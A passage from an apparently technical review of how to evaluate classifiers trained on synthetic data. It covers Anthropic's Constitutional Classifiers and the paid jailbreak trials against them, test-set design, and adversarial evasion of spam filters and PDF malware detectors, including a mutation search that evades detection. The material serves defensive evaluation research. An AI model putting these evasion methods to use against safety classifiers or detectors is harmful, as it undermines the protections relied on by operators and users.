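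The generator for Airpush was trained on 150 real records instead of 50, for three passes instead of one. That may have made its synthetic records more realistic, but Airpush is also a different and much larger family, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Rollinson and Polatidis recommend supplementing real samples with synthetic malware, and report that accuracy changed little when they combined the two. But the test sets for the combined data also included synthetic malware, so those scores do not show how well the classifiers did on real malware alone.

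In *Knowledge-to-Data*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of synthetic training data. They had four language models each generate a million records of Wi-Fi traffic, 97% of it normal and the rest from two kinds of attack. They trained classifiers on these records, then tested the classifiers on real traffic.

| Classifier | F1 on real traffic, across the four generators |
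|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.946–0.956 |
| Random forest | 0.909–0.930 |
| Neural network | 0.673–0.802 |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of language model used to generate the synthetic data. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that the language models reproduced the sharp rules of the Wi-Fi protocol, which decision trees can use directly, but not the finer random variation that neural networks rely on. Plain accuracy was at least 96.9% in every case, but a program that called all traffic normal would score about the same.

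The researchers had plenty of real data and used it to design the synthetic records. They examined 100,000 real records to find which values each feature can take and how the features depend on one another, then gave the generators rules based on what they found. They calibrated an early version of the rules by testing classifiers trained on the resulting data. The 0.956 therefore shows that a language model can produce useful training data from a detailed statistical summary of real traffic, which an operator could not have written without seeing that traffic.

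A preliminary experiment comes closer to that operator's position. Kampourakis and colleagues generated examples of recently disclosed attacks from descriptions, trained a LightGBM classifier on them, and tested it on real traffic that contained those attacks. The classifier's F1 was 0.72. It caught 71% of the attacks, and 27% of its alarms were false. Its accuracy was 83%, while flagging nothing would have scored 70%. These results are a useful start for attacks with no real training examples, but they are far below the results for attacks whose statistics the generators had received.

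### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a task for which real examples are rare and dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them. Engineers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes requests and answers of each kind, and further steps translate, reword and disguise them to add variety. The engineers also add harmless texts collected by contractors. One classifier screens the user's request, and another checks Claude's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway.

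The company tested two versions in different ways. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks, nobody got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

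Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version of the classifiers, focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On live traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The 95% figure applies only to this version, which was practical to deploy, and not to the earlier one that withstood the human attackers.

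Live traffic is a good test of false alarms because almost all requests are harmless, so most refusals are likely to be mistakes. It reveals little about missed attacks, since nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained. Held-out jailbreaks do measure missed attacks, but only for the methods the testers thought to include, and attackers who are free to try anything can look for others.

When Anthropic paid people to do that against a later system of the same design, they found several. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for that system and two replacements. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions, and the last column gives the number that succeeded on all eight.

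| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The same approach in two stages, to save computation | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Attackers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four universal jailbreaks against the older design. The one against the first replacement took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the first replacement is more robust, with about half as many vulnerabilities per query. But the numbers are too small to settle this. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the first replacement would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance.

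The final system adds probes and uses one as a first filter that takes little compute, much as McKenzie and colleagues recommend. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak. If attackers of this kind found them at a steady rate, this result would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 570 hours on average.

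That estimate does not apply to better-equipped attackers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system during its paid trial either, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

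## Designing an out-of-distribution test for a synthetically trained classifier

A held-out split of synthetic data cannot reveal what the generator missed or mislabelled, so developers also need a test on inputs that the generator did not write. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic conversations but averaged about 0.92 on the six outside datasets. The share of pairs of positive and negative examples ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from under 1% to about 8%.

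The practices of several research groups combine into a procedure of eight steps:

| Step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the inputs expected in use | Early real inputs fit none of the descriptions |
| 2. Choose several real test sets, including harmless items that look bad | Every set gives almost the same score |
| 3. Remove near-duplicates | Accuracy is much higher on test items that resemble training items |
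| 4. Train a second classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones | It succeeds by using a trivial cue, such as the style of quotation marks |
| 5. Have people label a sample without the generator's help | Their corrections mostly go in one direction |
| 6. Fix the threshold before looking at the results | False alarms are far more or less common than intended |
| 7. Report each set separately, including the worst | The worst set is also the smallest, so its score may be bad luck |
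| 8. Keep one set unopened until the end | It scores far below the sets used during development |

### Choosing the inputs

The description of expected inputs should cover their languages, formats, lengths and sources, and roughly how many will be bad. Without it, developers may test on whatever is easiest to get and not notice what is missing. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic conversations averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for their outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804. The description should also include the setting, which can change the correct label. A request for a share price is usually routine, but it can be high-stakes if the assistant supplies live trading data to a financial company. McKenzie and colleagues' probes missed many conversations whose stakes depended on context like this.

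Several test sets are necessary because even two sets of the same kind can give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left each out of training in turn, the main probe caught 91% of the requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench.

The harmless test items need to be chosen as carefully as the bad ones. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Their probes also flagged short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?". A test set of calm, full-length questions would have missed both problems.

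Bad and harmless items should come from the same sources, so that a classifier cannot separate them by recognising the source. Most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies also pair each user message with one harmful and one harmless reply. A probe that recognised only the topic would have an AUC of 0.5 on these pairs.

Developers can get test inputs from another generator, public datasets, live traffic or people who write them for the purpose. Each source can mislead.

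Testing on text from a second generator is easy and can expose a classifier that has learned patterns specific to the first. But if both generators receive the same instructions, they may leave out the same cases. In Checkervarty's experiments on high-stakes situations, describing the expected conversations improved the probes more than most changes of generator did. The purpose of the text also matters. ToolACE, a machine-written dataset about using software tools, differed more in word frequencies from McKenzie and colleagues' training text than four of their five human-written datasets did.

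Public datasets contain text that real people wrote, and many include labels. However, the language model that a probe uses may have been trained on that text, and the labels may follow a different definition from the one used to train the classifier. If researchers found the examples by searching for keywords, the dataset will also over-represent topics that match those keywords.

Live traffic, as used in Anthropic's tests, is better for measuring false alarms than missed attacks when attacks are rare. If one item in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about three bad ones. The "deployment samples" that improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes came from development portions of the outside datasets, not from live traffic.

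Written cases can isolate a particular weakness, as the "emergency" message did. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 cases to look for such weaknesses. The share that a classifier gets right depends on which difficulties the writers thought of, so it is not an estimate of the classifier's accuracy in use.

### Removing near-duplicates

A test item that closely resembles a training item mainly tests whether the classifier remembers the training item. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, removed near-duplicates from synthetic text in two stages. They first compared the synthetic texts with one another, then with the human-written dataset that had supplied examples for the generator's prompts.

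Lago and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of elements two texts share divided by the number of distinct elements across both texts. If the elements are words, "Please reset my password today" and "Please reset my password now" share four of six, for an index of 0.67. They set the limit at 0.4 and used MinHash, a fast approximation that makes searching large collections practical.

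Developers should run the same comparison between the test and training data, and within the test data. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies across datasets, and all of these prompts were harmless, so leaving out one dataset did not make all of its prompts new to the classifier.

Comparing wording will miss most translations and thorough paraphrases. It also cannot find test items in a language model's pretraining data, because a probe's developers usually cannot search that data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial vendors often do not disclose the sources of their training data. Test text that was written after the model's training ended, or kept private, avoids most of this problem.

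### Telling synthetic inputs from real ones

A second classifier, or discriminator, shows how far apart the synthetic and real inputs are. Developers label each input by its source, train the discriminator on part of the data, and compute its AUC on the rest. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) calls this method a classifier two-sample test and applies it to image generators. The more real photographs a generator had trained on, the harder its images were to distinguish from real ones.

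An AUC near 0.5 means the discriminator found no difference between the sources, and an AUC near 1 means it separates them almost perfectly. The result depends on what the discriminator can detect. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a classifier based on word counts detects only differences in word frequency. The paper uses a small neural network to detect differences in grammar and style as well.

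Developers should compare synthetic bad inputs with real bad ones, and synthetic harmless inputs with real harmless ones. Suppose half of the synthetic inputs are bad but only a tenth of the real ones are. A discriminator that could only tell bad inputs from harmless ones would have an AUC of 0.70 for separating synthetic inputs from real ones, even if the generator had imitated each class perfectly.

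In principle, a discriminator's failure could provide a guarantee. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the best possible discriminator on an even mixture of synthetic and real inputs. This discriminator answers "real" for exactly those inputs that are more common in the real data, so $2a-1$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of inputs. If the labelling rule is the same for both, the main classifier's error rates satisfy

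$$|e_{\text{real}}-e_{\text{synthetic}}|\leq 2a-1.$$

If the best possible discriminator had accuracy $a=0.55$, the two error rates could differ by at most ten percentage points. But developers don't have that discriminator. If theirs reaches 55%, a better one might reach 90%, and the bound would then be 80 points.

The labelling rule may also differ, and no discriminator that uses only inputs can detect that. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) swapped two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of a dataset, and none of the monitors that used only inputs detected a change.

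More often the discriminator succeeds, but the difference it found may not matter to the main classifier. In Odunlami and colleagues' experiments, a discriminator separated photographs from generated pictures almost perfectly, yet networks that did better on the generated pictures usually did better on the photographs too. Other measures of distance can also mislead. The Aya dataset of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers was the closest of the six datasets to McKenzie and colleagues' training text by word frequencies, but their probes had an AUC of 0.90 on it, compared with 0.95 on the more distant Anthropic conversations.

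*Failing Loudly* (2018) treats detecting a shift, describing it and judging whether it is harmful as separate goals. A discriminator is most helpful for describing the shift. Developers can read the real inputs that it most confidently classifies as real and look for what they have in common. If the cue is trivial, such as a missing full stop, they can standardise the formatting and retrain the discriminator.

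Evaluators need labelled real inputs to measure whether the difference between synthetic and real data harms the main classifier. They can then compare its error rate on real inputs that the discriminator mistakes for synthetic with its error rate on those the discriminator easily recognises as real. If the error rate is much higher on the easily recognised inputs, the classifier may have learned the generator's style. Those inputs may also simply be harder, so a better check is to rewrite some of them in the generator's style, without changing their meaning, and see whether the error rate falls.

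### Labels and thresholds

If the model that generated the training data also labels the test data, the test counts that model's misjudgements as correct answers. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o for both tasks and checked its labels by hand on 20 items from each outside dataset, with two people labelling each item. The people agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of labels and with each other on 78%. On the Aya dataset, where many prompts require knowledge of a particular culture, the figures were 75% and 58%.

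This check can reveal widespread disagreement but may miss a rarer mistake. If GPT-4o consistently mislabelled a kind of message that made up 5% of a dataset, a random sample of 20 would contain no such message 36% of the time. Checkervarty did more checking on two of the three tasks, where two language models had to agree with the intended label and people verified 30–40% of the samples by hand. However, requiring agreement may make the test easier by removing ambiguous cases.

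Wrong labels distort the measured false-positive rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a classifier catches 97% of bad items and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, but 1% of the items labelled harmless are really bad. Most of those mislabelled items will be flagged and counted as false positives, so the measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Testers should therefore recheck the flagged items labelled harmless, along with a random sample of the other items, because correcting only the labels that contradict the classifier would make it look better than it is.

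The threshold should also come from separate data. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. For a set of attacks hidden in emails, code and tables, the default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score 17 points below the best possible. A developer who chose the best threshold for each dataset after seeing the results would report scores that no operator could achieve on unlabelled traffic.

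To aim for a false-positive rate of 0.5%, developers can take 10,000 real harmless items that are not in the test, set the threshold so that the classifier flags 50 of them, and then leave it unchanged. Researchers who report the usual "detection rate at 1% false positives" normally calculate the threshold from the test scores instead. In use, the same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates on different data. With a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's main probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, 2.0% in another and 7.6% in a third, even though all three consist of ordinary requests to a chatbot.

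### How many items a test needs

A classifier that makes no mistakes on a small test may still make many in use. If its true false-positive rate is $p$, the probability of no false alarm among $n$ independent harmless items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no false alarms in 3,000 harmless items, the limit is about 0.1%, so there could still be as many as 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless items. Developers would need 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm to lower the limit to 0.01%. One false alarm in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and five raise it to about 0.35%.

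Many test sets are too small to support claims about low false-positive rates. WildJailbreak has 210 harmless requests, so even a classifier that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%. McKenzie and colleagues use a test set of 86 conversations between doctors and patients, half of them low-stakes. One false positive among those 43 gives a rate of 2.3%, so the set cannot measure performance at a 1% false-positive rate.

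The formula assumes independent items. If 3,000 messages are 300 messages with ten near-copies of each, the classifier will probably treat all the copies of a message alike. The limit is then closer to 1% than to 0.1%, which is another reason to remove near-duplicates.

Measuring detection rates takes fewer items because the rates are usually further from 0% or 100% and operators rarely need them to a tenth of a point. If a classifier catches 81% of bad items, the margin of error is about 5.4 points either way with 200 bad items and about 2.4 points with 1,000. Comparing classifiers also requires planning the sample size. For the image test *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used 4,368 pictures for each type and strength of distortion so that a three-point difference between models would be statistically significant.

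### A drop that accuracy hides

Suppose a company trains a filter on synthetic messages. On held-out synthetic messages, it catches 97% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On real messages, the rates are 81% and 2%. The table applies each pair of rates to a million messages, of which 1,000 are bad.

| | Expected from the synthetic test | Expected from the real test |
|---|---|---|
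| Bad messages caught | 970 | 810 |
| Bad messages missed | 30 | 190 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 16% | 4% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, but the filter misses more than six times as many bad messages and raises four times as many false alarms. If the company hired enough reviewers to read 6,000 flagged messages, they could have read all the flags expected from the synthetic test. At the real rates, the filter flags 20,790 messages. A random 6,000 of these would contain about 234 bad messages, less than a quarter of the bad messages in the traffic. Raising the threshold would reduce the reviewers' work, but the filter would then miss more than 190 bad messages.

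If the two tests had contained equal numbers of bad and harmless messages, accuracy would have fallen from 98.3% to 89.5%, and the problem would have been easier to see.

The real test may also leave considerable uncertainty. If the 2% came from 20 false alarms among 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%. Precision would then range from less than 3% to about 6%, even if the detection rate were exactly 81%.

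Checking the filter's output after deployment would not easily reveal the missed messages either. Reviewers who read 5,000 random messages that the filter had let through would find one bad message on average. The company therefore still needs test sets with many known bad messages, even when it has plenty of live traffic.

### Reporting the worst set

An average over all the test data can hide a source on which the classifier is useless. Fomin also tested a language model as a detector, instructed to act as a security analyst. It caught 93% of hidden instructions, with an overall false-positive rate of 18.9%. But it wrongly flagged 40.6% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and 91.1% of the harmless emails in another, which would make it unusable for screening an office's email.

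Yu and colleagues observe that researchers who study under-represented groups usually report the worst group's result, while those who study transfer to new sources usually report the average. An operator who doesn't know which source will grow next year needs both. The worst result also needs a margin of error, because chance tends to push the lowest of several scores below the true rate. If a classifier's true catch rate is 90% on each of ten sets of 100 bad items, its lowest score will be about 85% on average.

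The test report should include the same classifier's result on the original held-out data, at the same threshold. Otherwise developers may present a gain on new inputs as a general improvement when performance on the original inputs has fallen.

### How test sets wear out

Choosing the version of a classifier that scores best on an out-of-distribution test set inflates the winning score, just as it does on an ordinary test set. If 20 versions each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best score on 500 test items would be about 83% on average. The inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one classifier make many of the same mistakes.

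Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this effect on images. Choosing training settings by accuracy on the new kind of image, rather than by held-out accuracy on the old kinds, raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When one choice of settings had to serve three new kinds of image at once, the advantage shrank by 35% to 79%. With repeated use, several test sets therefore become unreliable more slowly than one, at least when developers use them only to choose settings.

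The damage can be far greater when developers know how the test was built. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about pictures. Its makers wanted to penalise models that guessed from the wording without looking at the picture, so they divided the data to make common training answers rare in the test. For example, if most training questions with a certain opening had the answer "yes", most test questions with that opening had the answer "no".

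Most of the published methods relied on knowledge of this reversal, and almost all used the test set to choose between versions. Teney and colleagues then wrote a program that never looked at the pictures. It guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training:

| | Yes-or-no questions | Number questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method on the changed test | 73% | 31% |
| Reversed random guessing on the changed test | 83% | 49% |
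| Reversed random guessing on held-out training questions | 55% | 11% |

The program beat every published method in the comparison on these two kinds of question, although it was useless in practice. Its poor results on held-out training questions revealed this. The usual practice would have hidden the problem, because researchers retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring performance on ordinary questions.

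A test set also stops being out-of-distribution when developers use it to repair the classifier. If a filter flags too much office mail, developers may add mail from the same source to the training data. False alarms on that source will probably fall, as they did when Fomin's probe was trained on Enron messages. But the new score is in-distribution, and the next unfamiliar source may cause just as many false alarms.

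Pretraining can have the same effect without anyone intending it. ImageNet-C, a standard test from 2019, adds blur, noise and similar defects to photographs. Li and colleagues found pictures with such defects in LAION, a huge collection of web images that developers use for training, so they created stranger distortions, such as rebuilding each photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead removed drawings and other non-photographic images from the training data. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's success on such images came from having seen similar ones during training.

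To keep test sets useful for longer, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping them private and regularly adding new examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests using a test set about once per paper and replacing it from time to time. Replacement makes scores from different years harder to compare, but the book notes that medical researchers cope with the same problem because they can't test two drugs on exactly the same people.

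For a single classifier, the simplest protection is to keep one source out of development entirely. McKenzie and colleagues had development data for only four of their six datasets. They used it to choose their main probe design, and could not tune on samples from the other two sources. A different design then scored slightly higher on the test data, which they reported, but they kept their original choice. If they had switched, they would have been using the test data for development, and would have needed a new dataset to measure the chosen probe fairly.

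## Experiments in which an attacker responds to the classifier

Apart from the paid attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, the tests described so far used inputs that nobody had written to defeat the classifier being tested. Keeping a test set private does not change that. To measure how a classifier performs against an attacker, researchers have to supply one, usually a program that alters bad items until the classifier lets them through. They call the attack adaptive if they designed it against that particular classifier.

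### The spam game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and a spammer. In one version, the operator gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam message and loses 10 for each legitimate message that the filter blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added to it, because padding makes a sales pitch less effective. A rational spammer therefore adds at most 20 words, and leaves the message unchanged if 20 would not get it past the filter.

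The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with the odds that any message is spam. For each word in the message, it then multiplies those odds by the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. With the operator's payoffs above, it should block a message when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. Suppose the odds that a message is spam are a million to 1, and the spammer adds words that are 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each added word divides the odds by about 20. Four words bring the odds to about 6 to 1, still above the threshold, and a fifth brings them to about 0.3 to 1, so the message gets through.

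Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter against a spammer who had full knowledge of it. They used Ling-Spam, a dataset of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. One variant of the game penalized the spammer for each letter added, and another had the spammer replace words with synonyms.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects the attack |
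|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

On untouched mail, the ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages, so its accuracy was 96.7%. When the spammer could add words, the filter missed every spam message and its accuracy fell to 83.3%, slightly below the 83.4% that a filter that blocked nothing would have scored.

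The filter in the last column works backwards from what the spammer would do. For each message $x'$, it finds all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. If a message contains exactly the padding that this spammer would choose, the filter treats it as probable spam. Under the word attack, the filter missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed without an attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. But the filter had an exact model of the spammer's method and costs, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed.

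Switching to a different collection of mail harmed the filters far less than a spammer who adapted to them. Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on 1,431 messages from another collection, made up of spam, conference announcements and job notices. The results were "only marginally worse" than those of filters trained on the second collection. The two collections may be fairly similar, since both contain academic mail, and the researchers removed the effect of their different shares of spam. Still, a filter that worked on the second collection caught none of the spam in Ling-Spam once the spammer could add 20 words.

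### Finding good words without seeing the filter

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much spammers could achieve without them. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but maximum-entropy training chooses the weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to flag 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. At that setting, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

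A good word is one that the filter associates with legitimate mail. The table shows how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, best list | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, best list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
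| First good words found by sending test messages | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by sending test messages | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words backfired. Spammers were already padding their messages with them, so adding more made a message look more like spam.

The figures of 112 and 149 somewhat favour the spammer, because they come from the best of four word lists for each filter, and a spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use. The list that worked best against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles. It worked worst against the maximum-entropy filter, where the spammer needed 735 words from it.

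The spammer gets that feedback by sending test messages. The spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A larger target justifies more test messages. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages through, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

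In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) also study how much a spammer can learn from a filter's yes-or-no answers. They consider any filter that adds up weights for the presence of words, and a spammer who starts with one message that it blocks and one that it passes. They prove that the spammer can find a version of the blocked message that gets through with at most twice the smallest possible number of word changes, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the filter to do this. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict may be computationally intractable.

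### What an attack test has to specify

The number of words needed in these experiments depends heavily on what the spammer knows and is allowed to change. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) therefore ask testers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities before choosing an attack. The capabilities include a limit on changes, such as a maximum number of words, and any rules about what must stay intact. The tester then looks for the best attack that these assumptions allow.

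In their spam experiment, the attacker wants to get as much spam through as possible and knows every weight in the filter. The attacker can add or disguise up to $n$ words per message. The best attack on a filter that adds up word weights is to go through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, adding those that count as signs of legitimate mail and disguising those that count as signs of spam, until $n$ words have been changed.

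Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The filters combined two training methods with four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The researchers repeated the attack with increasing budgets $n$ and plotted each filter's performance against $n$. This plot is called a security evaluation curve, and its first point, at $n=0$, is the ordinary test score.

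All eight filters scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, so an operator relying only on that result could have chosen any of them. Their scores then fell at very different rates as the attacker changed more words. A logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the others at every budget above zero. By 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

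The right-hand end of such a curve may exaggerate the danger, because the experiment changed lists of words rather than actual messages. A short advertisement with 50 disguised words might be too garbled to sell anything. An operator choosing a filter should probably give more weight to its performance at small budgets.

Biggio and colleagues also applied their method to a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint together. At one setting, ordinary testing showed that it would accept 0.1% of impostors. An impostor with a perfect copy of the real user's face got through 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. Perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption, but the experiment refutes the common belief that an attacker would have to fake both the face and the fingerprint.

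### PDF malware that still works

An attacker who alters malware has to make sure it still runs, whereas altered spam only has to remain persuasive. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes an attack designed to meet this requirement against PDFrate and Hidost, two detectors of malicious PDF files. PDFrate uses properties such as the number and position of objects in a file, while Hidost uses how the objects are nested. *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2016) reports accuracy on ordinary test data of 99.76% for PDFrate and 99.96% for Hidost.

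The simulated attacker knew roughly what kind of features the detectors used and could see the score they gave to any file, but knew nothing else about how they worked. The attacker could submit as many files as necessary, and the detectors did not change in the meantime. The search went as follows:

1. Make 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing parts, using material from harmless PDFs.
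2. Open each variant on an isolated virtual computer and check that it still tries to contact the same internet addresses.
3. Replace the variants that no longer work, and keep the ones that look most harmless to the detector.
4. Alter these again, for up to 20 rounds, until a working variant gets through.

The search succeeded against both detectors for all 500 malicious files in the experiment. On one desktop computer, it took less than six days for PDFrate and about two days for Hidost.

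Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests why the test scores were so high. One malicious file had a PDFrate score of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. After the search inserted some ordinary pages, its score fell to 0.43, which counts as harmless. The most influential change was in the number of fonts. Most malicious files in the training data had none, because their creators had not bothered to include any text. The lack of fonts was therefore a good sign of malware in the collected data, but an attacker can add fonts without affecting what the malware does.

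Hidost had also done badly before the attack began. Xu and colleagues took malicious PDFs apart, reassembled them and kept 1,384 that still worked. PDFrate caught 1,378 of these and Hidost only 502. Rebuilding the files may have changed the structure that Hidost relies on, although nobody had tried to fool it. The experiment used the 500 files that both detectors caught, so the 100% evasion rate excludes the malware that Hidost already missed.

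### What a failed attack shows

Hidost's developers had also tested it against an attacker. Under what they called the strongest conceivable attack of its kind, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. They suggested that Hidost was hard to evade because it used a complicated nonlinear formula. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was suited to simpler, linear classifiers. They conclude that surviving an attack designed for something else is not useful evidence that a classifier would survive stronger attacks designed for it.

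Xu and colleagues are equally cautious about their own method, since a skilled person could find changes that a random search would miss. Unlike a certificate, a failed attack can't prove that a classifier is robust.

Keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable defence either. For 388 of the 500 files, the variants that Xu and colleagues made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate. An attacker with a copy of Hidost could therefore have prepared evasive variants of most of the files without submitting any to PDFrate. Variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files.

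Attackers do not usually see a detector's exact score, but they can sometimes evade it with less information. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports a 100% evasion rate against the same two detectors with more limited feedback, outperforming earlier methods that used the scores. PDFrate was also a public online service that gave an exact score to anyone who submitted a file, as *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* describes.

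### Are more accurate classifiers harder to evade?

Biggio and Roli compare two hypothetical classifiers whose security evaluation curves cross. Suppose filter A catches 98% of ordinary spam and 40% after spammers change ten words, while filter B catches 96% and 85%. A test on ordinary spam favours A, but B is the better choice if many spammers will change ten words.

Among the Hotmail filters, the maximum-entropy filter caught more ordinary spam than naive Bayes but was easier to defeat when spammers could send test messages. Nine well-chosen words were then enough to get half of its blocked spam through, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Without test messages, the maximum-entropy filter was harder to defeat, requiring 149 words compared with 112 for naive Bayes.

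The maximum-entropy filter was easier to defeat than naive Bayes because it relied more heavily on a few very informative features. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that a total of −1 would get a typical blocked message through. The strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum-entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. Relying on a few features can improve accuracy on ordinary mail, but an attacker who finds those features needs only a few of them. When Lowd and Meek trained a maximum-entropy filter with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

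Size does not guarantee robustness in language models either. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models of different sizes into classifiers and attacked them by adding a short string of text to each input. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had been right about the original input, so the result excludes ordinary mistakes.

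On film reviews, accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 86% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, and the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to less than 20%. On comparing the lengths of two words, accuracy rose from 88% to 96% with no apparent gain in robustness. On spam, even the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate, and the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

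Together, these experiments show that an operator can't infer a classifier's robustness from its held-out accuracy, especially when all the candidates score above 95%. They don't show that higher accuracy makes a classifier easier to attack.

### Retraining on the attacks

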